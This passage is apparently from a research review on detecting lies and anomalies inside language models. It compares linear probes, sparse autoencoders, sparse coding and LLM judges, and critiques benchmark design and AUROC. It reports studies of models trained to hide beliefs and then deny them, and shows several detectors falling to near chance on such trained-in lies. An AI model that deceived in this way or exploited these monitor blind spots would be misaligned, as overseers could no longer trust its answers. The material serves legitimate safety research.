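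Across 2,000 probes, the instruction used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the known-facts questions from 0.374 to 0.697. Picking the best instruction for each dataset gave an average AUROC of 0.797, but someone running a monitor would need labels to do this. A single instruction chosen on a small validation set averaged 0.721.

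*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) covers eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. All are linear, and they differ most in their training data, so if one performs poorly, that is weak evidence against linear probes in general.

The choice of model may matter too. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 models with between two billion and one trillion parameters, and all the detectors tended to do better on more capable models that had been instructed to lie. Gemma 2 9B is fairly small, so results from it may understate how well the same probe would work on a larger model.

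### Models trained to hide what they know

When a prompt tells a model to lie, that instruction may make it easy to detect. Cooney and colleagues therefore also trained 13 models to hide something without any such prompt. One assumed that its user was female. When asked to translate a sentence about buying a baguette into French, it used feminine forms. When asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

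The lie looks almost identical to an honest answer. The researchers compared it with the model's truthful "no" to control questions, such as whether it knew the user's age. A detector that looked for unusual wording would find little difference between the answers.

They tested four detectors:

- The probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had introduced read the activations during the answer.
- A "Did-You-Lie" probe read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had lied.
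- A third classifier used the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" in reply to unrelated questions.
- Another language model judged the written reasoning that the model produced before answering.

The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. When prompts told the original models to lie, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the Did-You-Lie probe fell to 0.65 and the other two to 0.52 and 0.50, while the language-model judge scored 0.82.

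Here the simple methods failed, and a judge that used much more compute succeeded. But the judge read text, so its success does not support attribution or sparse autoencoders. The test also favored the judge. To be sure that the models were lying, Cooney and colleagues chose models that stated their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning, which the judge read. They acknowledge that this explains part of the judge's score.

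Their precaution addresses Smith and colleagues' worry that planted deception may be only a reflex. A fine-tuned model may also have come to believe what it says. A lie detector shouldn't flag either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other groups had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Detectors may therefore score poorly on such models because statements labeled as lies aren't lies, rather than because the detectors are weak.

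More flexible probes are a closer alternative to linear ones because they use the same activations. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes polynomial classifiers, which add products of activations to a linear probe's weighted sum. It also notes that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated.

A small example shows why products could help. Suppose one activation is 1 when the claim, ignoring any "not", is true and −1 when it is false, and another is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. "The sky is blue" gives (1, 1) and "the sky is not green" gives (−1, −1), and both are true. "The sky is green" gives (−1, 1) and "the sky is not blue" gives (1, −1), and both are false. No weighted sum of the two activations with a single cut-off separates the true statements from the false ones, but their product is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every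 false one.

Polynomial classifiers have matched or beaten small neural-network probes of the same size on large safety datasets, according to *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Both methods are nonlinear, so the comparison does not show how far a linear probe would fall behind on hidden lies.

### New combinations of familiar features

A model's activations may also lack an obvious cue because every concept in them is familiar and only the combination is new. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, created artificial data to test this case. They assume that activations y are a weighted sum of a few active concepts z:

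y = Wz

Each column of W is the direction for one concept. When there are more concepts than activations (superposition), the directions have to overlap, so a concept can have its own direction even though no linear probe detects it reliably.

Suppose there are two activations and three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and two concepts are active at a time. A probe for concept 1 trains on examples where concepts 1 and 2 are active, which give (1, 1), and examples where 2 and 3 are active, which give (−1, 0). The line halfway between those points classifies both correctly. But when concepts 1 and 3 appear together for the first time, they give (0, −1), which falls on the wrong side of the line, so the probe misses concept 1.

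Sparse coding finds the correct concepts by searching, for each input, for a few that together reproduce the activations. If amounts can't be negative and at most two concepts are active, only concepts 1 and 3 together can produce (0, −1). A sparse autoencoder also represents each input with a few active features, but its encoder computes them with a fixed function learned from the training data instead of running a new search for each input.

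Theory suggests that the difference could be large in real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that, with a million concepts and 100 active at once, a search would need about 920 activations and a linear readout about 20,000. These figures ignore constant factors, but Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 activations per token fall between them.

The researchers trained without certain combinations of concepts, then tested on them. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both did poorly. Sparse coding with the true directions was about 97% accurate, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions from data, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned the directions badly and was less accurate than the probe.

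The autoencoders also failed mainly because their directions were wrong. Replacing the encoder with a fresh search over the same directions for each input hardly helped. So one complex method succeeded where the simple one failed, but a more popular complex method failed too. This gives some support to the view that better complex methods are still to come, but the evidence comes only from artificial data where the assumptions behind sparse coding hold exactly.

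The tests on real language models did not include new combinations of concepts. On eight text-classification datasets, sparse coding with learned directions averaged 95.79% accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe 95.62%, and a sparse autoencoder 94.63%. No public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text, so we don't know whether the large advantage seen on artificial data would appear there.

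Some of the detectors in the quirky experiments would also have trouble detecting new combinations. The count of newly active sparse-autoencoder features stays at zero if each feature has been active before, and the score that treats features as independent ignores which ones occur together. A full Mahalanobis distance on the activations could flag an unusual pairing, but it would be just as likely to flag a harmless one.

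## Can these benchmarks tell a good detector from a mediocre one?

Two detectors with the same score may be equally good, or the test may be unable to show a difference between them. Anyone who concludes from the near-ties that simple methods are enough has to rule out the second possibility, and the scores for individual quirky datasets make that difficult.

### The best score on each dataset

Johnston and colleagues list the highest AUROC that any detector reached on each dataset and the average over all detectors. These figures appear to cover online detectors that combine their scores across layers.

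| Dataset | Llama, best | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Mistral, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 0.878 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| Sentiment | 0.741 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.488 |
| Hemisphere | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.804 |
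| Population | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.909 |
| Science questions | 0.572 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.524 |
| NLI | 0.558 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.736 |

On Llama, at least one detector got a perfect score on every arithmetic dataset, and none got above 0.741 on any other.

When a baseline already scores perfectly, as on these datasets, the results can't show that a new method is better. They can still show that it is worse, as attribution was on multiplication.

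Llama had not learned the faulty rule on NLI, science questions and hemisphere. If it processes Alice's and Bob's questions in the same way on these datasets, a flawless detector of unusual processing should score about 0.5, the same as a useless one. Even with perfect scores on the other seven datasets, the flawless detector would average only 0.85 over all ten.

That leaves population and sentiment. Suppose a new detector raised the best sentiment score from 0.741 to 0.941 and matched the best existing score everywhere else. This large improvement would raise the ten-dataset average by only 0.02.

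The detectors have more room to differ on Mistral, and they do. With the local outlier factor as the scoring rule, attribution to a probe scores 0.941 on hemisphere, well ahead of activations. Hemisphere and NLI on Mistral, and sentiment on both models, are the four combinations of dataset and model where the test could most easily show a difference. Attribution leads on all of them except sentiment on Mistral, but four cases are too few to establish which kind of feature is better. The averages are nearly tied partly because some datasets could not show a difference, and partly because large differences cancel out.

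### Labels that may not mark an anomaly

The dataset of science questions has another flaw. Its correct answers are nearly all "true" in the trusted set and nearly all "false" in the test set, so a detector may treat a correct "false" for Alice as unusual. If Bob's rule leads the model to answer "true", his question will look more like the trusted ones than hers does, and the detector will wrongly rank hers as more anomalous.

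Eight of the nine combined scores on Llama are below 0.5, and the lowest is 0.340. That is as far from chance as 0.660, so the detector was probably responding to something. It was probably not Bob's rule, because Llama had not learned that rule on this dataset.

The population dataset has an equally extreme reversal. All of Alice's easy questions have the answer "true", and none of her test questions do. Detection still worked on Mistral, where the best score was 0.987, so reversed labels do not always prevent it. But they may have contributed to the poor results on Llama. If they did, sentiment is the only one of Llama's ten datasets that gives a clean comparison with room for improvement. Johnston and colleagues kept both datasets to test how well detectors cope with such a shift, but they describe its size as extreme and unintended.

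Modular addition on Mistral raises the opposite concern. The best detector scored 0.999, even though the paper reports that the model started to overfit before it had learned to treat the two characters differently. The model may have processed Bob's questions differently without changing its answers much. A simpler explanation is that the detector responded to which list a name came from. If so, the same cue may have contributed to high scores on the datasets the models did learn.

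### Choosing a layer with the test labels

One attribution detector has an AUROC of 0.322 on Llama's sentiment dataset when it combines its scores across layers, the worst result of any detector there. At layer 31 alone it scores 0.809, higher than any detector's combined score, including quantum entropy's. Someone who reported only the best layer would rank it first, but an operator would not know which layer to use.

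The choice of layer also affects the overall comparison. Johnston and colleagues list layer 31 as this detector's best on all ten Llama datasets, so they seem to have chosen it once instead of separately for each. Using layer 31 throughout would raise the detector's average from 0.639 to 0.712. The average for Mahalanobis distance on activations would rise from 0.741 to 0.769 at its own listed layer, layer 10. The gap between the two detectors would shrink from 0.102 to 0.057.

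A detector with no signal can look useful if only its best layer is reported. If a test has 100 normal and 100 anomalous inputs, the AUROC of a useless detector varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 32 independent scores would average about 0.58. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller, but picking the best of several detectors also biases the result upward. Llama's best scores of 0.558 to 0.583 on four datasets are therefore weak evidence that any detector worked on them. A fair procedure would choose the layer on some datasets and report results on others.

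### What AUROC hides near the ceiling

A simple model shows how much a near-perfect AUROC can conceal. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for normal inputs, and the same distribution shifted up by d for anomalous ones. The difference between a random anomalous score and a random normal score then has mean d and variance 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

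AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The same formula gives very different rewards for improvement at different points on the scale:

| Change in d | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.998 | 0.99999 |

The second improvement is four times as large as the first but changes the AUROC by only 0.002. If a monitor may raise a false alarm on only one normal input in 10,000, however, the detector with d = 4 catches about 61% of anomalies, and the one with d = 6 catches about 99%.

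Detectors that score 0.998 and 1.000 on quirky addition could differ this much in practice. The published AUROCs do not show whether they do.

### What an AUROC of 0.95 means when anomalies are rare

In the same model, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the anomalies if its cut-off wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33, which puts the mean anomalous score 2.33 standard deviations above the normal mean. The 1% cut-off is at the same point, so half of the anomalous scores lie above it.

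Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous. For every 10,000 inputs, the detector raises about 100 false alarms and catches half an anomaly on average, or 200 false alarms per anomaly caught. To still catch half of the anomalies but have half of its alarms be real, it could flag only one normal input in 20,000, which would require an AUROC of about 0.997. Much of the range that matters to an operator lies between 0.95 and 1, where the quirky comparisons are least informative.

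AUROC does not even fix how many anomalies a detector catches at a given false-alarm rate, because anomalous scores can be more or less spread out than normal ones. These three detectors all have an AUROC of 0.95:

| Standard deviation of anomalous scores | Anomalies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |

A tie in AUROC between a simple and a complex detector could therefore hide a clear advantage for either.

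### Problems that one line of code could solve

Researchers who look for anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings or heartbeats, had a similar dispute a few years earlier. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) called a problem trivial if one line of basic MATLAB code could solve it without calling a ready-made learning algorithm. By that definition, 316 of the 367 series in a popular Yahoo benchmark were trivial. The line of code flags a point when the series jumps by more than a threshold, which in more complicated versions depends on the size of recent jumps.

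Wu and Keogh were making a point about the data. Their results aren't a fair contest between detectors, because they searched for settings that worked on each series separately. They compare the situation to a deep-learning system that distinguishes two species of mosquito in photographs. If one line of code got perfect results on the same photographs, nobody would think it was a useful classifier. People would suspect an accident, such as one species being photographed in colour and the other in black and white. They would also have less confidence in the original result, although the deep-learning system might still be good.

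Two other flaws that Wu and Keogh found have parallels in the quirky experiments. Some time-series datasets contain so many anomalies that the task is closer to ordinary classification, and anomalies are also common in the quirky tests. Some time-series labels are also wrong. For example, only one of two almost identical dips in a Yahoo series is labeled an anomaly. Similarly, every question from Bob in the quirky experiments is labeled anomalous, whether or not the model did anything unusual.

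Simple methods still do well on older benchmarks of this kind. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) used linear regression to predict each point from the preceding ones and scored it by the size of the error. This matched or beat recent deep-learning detectors across a range of widely used datasets. Their theoretical explanation is that if normal data come from a stationary Gaussian process (a standard model of random curves whose statistics do not change over time) and the detector sees a fixed stretch of the past, the ideal anomaly score reduces to the squared error of a linear prediction. A deep network can add nothing on such data, so they call for benchmarks with richer structure over time.

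### Rankings after the repair

*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a repaired benchmark of 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Four people helped check it for wrong labels and other flaws. Liu and Paparrizos tuned 40 detectors on one set of series and compared them on another.

Simple methods still did well. On series with a single measurement, Sub-PCA ranked first. It finds the main directions of variation among short windows of the data and scores each window by how much of it lies outside those directions. More than half of the top 12 methods were statistical. On series with several measurements, a plain convolutional network ranked first and a version of PCA ranked third. Elaborate transformers generally did worse than simpler networks.

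More recent methods score higher than those winners. The scores below use VUS-PR, which rewards a detector for catching anomalies with few false alarms and tolerates small errors in timing. The first four rows come from *No Scale Left Behind* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the last comes from *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector | How it scores a stretch of data | Single measurement | Several measurements |
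|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Transformer | Compares learned and expected patterns of attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Sub-PCA | Departure from the main directions of variation | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| PaAno | Distance from normal stretches, as represented by a small network | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| MSCAD | Error when transformers rebuild the data at three time scales | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| LEAP | Error in predicting hidden stretches, plus distance from normal ones | 0.62 | 0.52 |

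*PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) trains a network to place neighbouring stretches close together, then uses a nearest-neighbour distance as the anomaly score. LEAP also uses distances between learned representations, and corrects them for local density as the local outlier factor does.

Rankings still depend on the benchmark. *Just Repair* (2026) reports that an attention-based detector came first on the TSB-AD series with several measurements but did poorly on the archive that Wu and Keogh created to replace the flawed datasets. Matrix Profile, which only measures how far each stretch is from its closest match elsewhere in the series, came first there. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.292, compared with 0.201 for the best neural network.

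This history supports part of each explanation for the near-ties. The old benchmarks were too easy, but simple methods remained competitive when the data improved. Their lead on TSB-AD in 2024 was good evidence that simple methods were enough, but it lasted only about two years. Even on a good benchmark, a lead is evidence only about the methods tried so far. The way TSB-AD was built may also have favoured existing methods, since for part of the collection Liu and Paparrizos kept only the 40% of series where the best score from any current detector was highest.

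The time-series results are also only loosely comparable to mechanistic anomaly detection. Sub-PCA works on raw measurements, while a Mahalanobis distance on a language model's activations uses a representation that a large network has learned. This makes it more similar to PaAno, which combines a learned representation with a simple distance. On that view, the time-series results are fairly encouraging for activation statistics, although the language model's representation wasn't trained to separate normal from anomalous processing.

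### Can benchmarks identify a better sparse autoencoder?

The measures researchers use to develop sparse autoencoders also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing these autoencoders. Part of the audit used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so that Chanin could measure how closely each autoencoder's features matched those directions.

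One test trains a probe on 16 of an autoencoder's features, and almost every autoencoder reached an accuracy above 0.99. Their true quality, measured as the average similarity between learned and real directions, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test had the same ceiling problem as quirky arithmetic.

Two other tests were worse. In one, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male, then switch off the features related to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. A perfect autoencoder, built from the true directions, scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other test measures whether switching off a few features damages a probe for one category while leaving probes for other categories intact. In some common settings, scores on this test fell as the autoencoders were trained for longer.

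Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, three times each with different random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the four designs, and four of those seven just measure how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs activations. On several others, each seed produced a different winner, so the result of a single run would mostly be noise.

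The most reliable measure of usefulness was a version of the test by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used 113 datasets where the suite's original probing test used 5. Their finding that sparse autoencoders added little to ordinary probes therefore rests on an unusually sound measure, and the audit gives no reason to dismiss it. But the audit also supports the idea that better complex methods may still come. Developers who cannot measure which of two autoencoders is better may discard real improvements, so the autoencoders that Johnston and colleagues tested may be well short of what is possible.

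### What a discriminating test needs

A better benchmark would need tasks of intermediate difficulty, where existing detectors do clearly better than chance but leave room for improvement. Researchers could look for such tasks by varying how strongly they train the behaviour into the model and reporting every detector's score at each strength. Training strength can matter a great deal. The activation detectors that Keenan and colleagues tested nearly caught up with functional attribution once the models had learned the simple trigger well. Researchers should not pick datasets because the Mahalanobis distance does badly on them, since that would favour any rival.

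The benchmark would also need a control detector that uses only the text and is fitted to the same trusted examples, since word counts alone can sometimes match a probe. This control should also use the model's output if the output might reveal the anomaly. Running the activation detectors on the model before fine-tuning would also be useful, because that model has no planted behaviour and any success there must come from the prompts.

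Neither control would show whether a detector is responding to Bob's name or to his rule. To test that, researchers could train a model to recognise which of the two lists a name belongs to, perhaps by sometimes asking it, and to answer all other questions correctly. A detector that still separated the two groups on those other questions would be responding to the names.

Researchers should also verify that the anomaly exists. At a minimum, the model should give Bob's answers on unfamiliar questions where he and Alice disagree, and researchers should exclude datasets that fail this check from any average. The anomaly is harder to verify on questions where Bob and Alice agree, because the output is the same whichever rule the model uses. Researchers could look for the components that implement Bob's rule when the two disagree, then test whether altering those components also affects the model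 when they agree.

Results should include the share of anomalies caught at low false-alarm rates, with the cut-off chosen on separate data. Measuring such low rates takes many normal inputs. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% depends on a single input if the test has 1,000 normal inputs, but on about 100 if it has 100,000. Measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are real, are also informative if anomalies are as rare in the test as in use. Guo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.89 for MSCAD on single-measurement series, but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.52.

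Finally, ten datasets are too few to detect small differences reliably. On Llama, activations score an average of 0.032 higher than attribution when both use the local outlier factor. The gap ranges from 0.162 in favour of activations on science questions to 0.171 in favour of attribution on sentiment. Treating the ten datasets as a random sample of possible tasks gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.10 for the average gap, so the data are also consistent with a small advantage for attribution. If gaps on new datasets varied as much, researchers would need about 60 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.032.

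A larger benchmark can distinguish detectors whose scores are close. *Just Repair* used 180 series and found that a gap of 0.033 between the two leading detectors was statistically significant. Half of the quirky datasets are arithmetic, and most detectors do well on all five, so these datasets provide less independent evidence than five different kinds of task would. Adding new kinds of task would therefore help much more than adding more arithmetic datasets.
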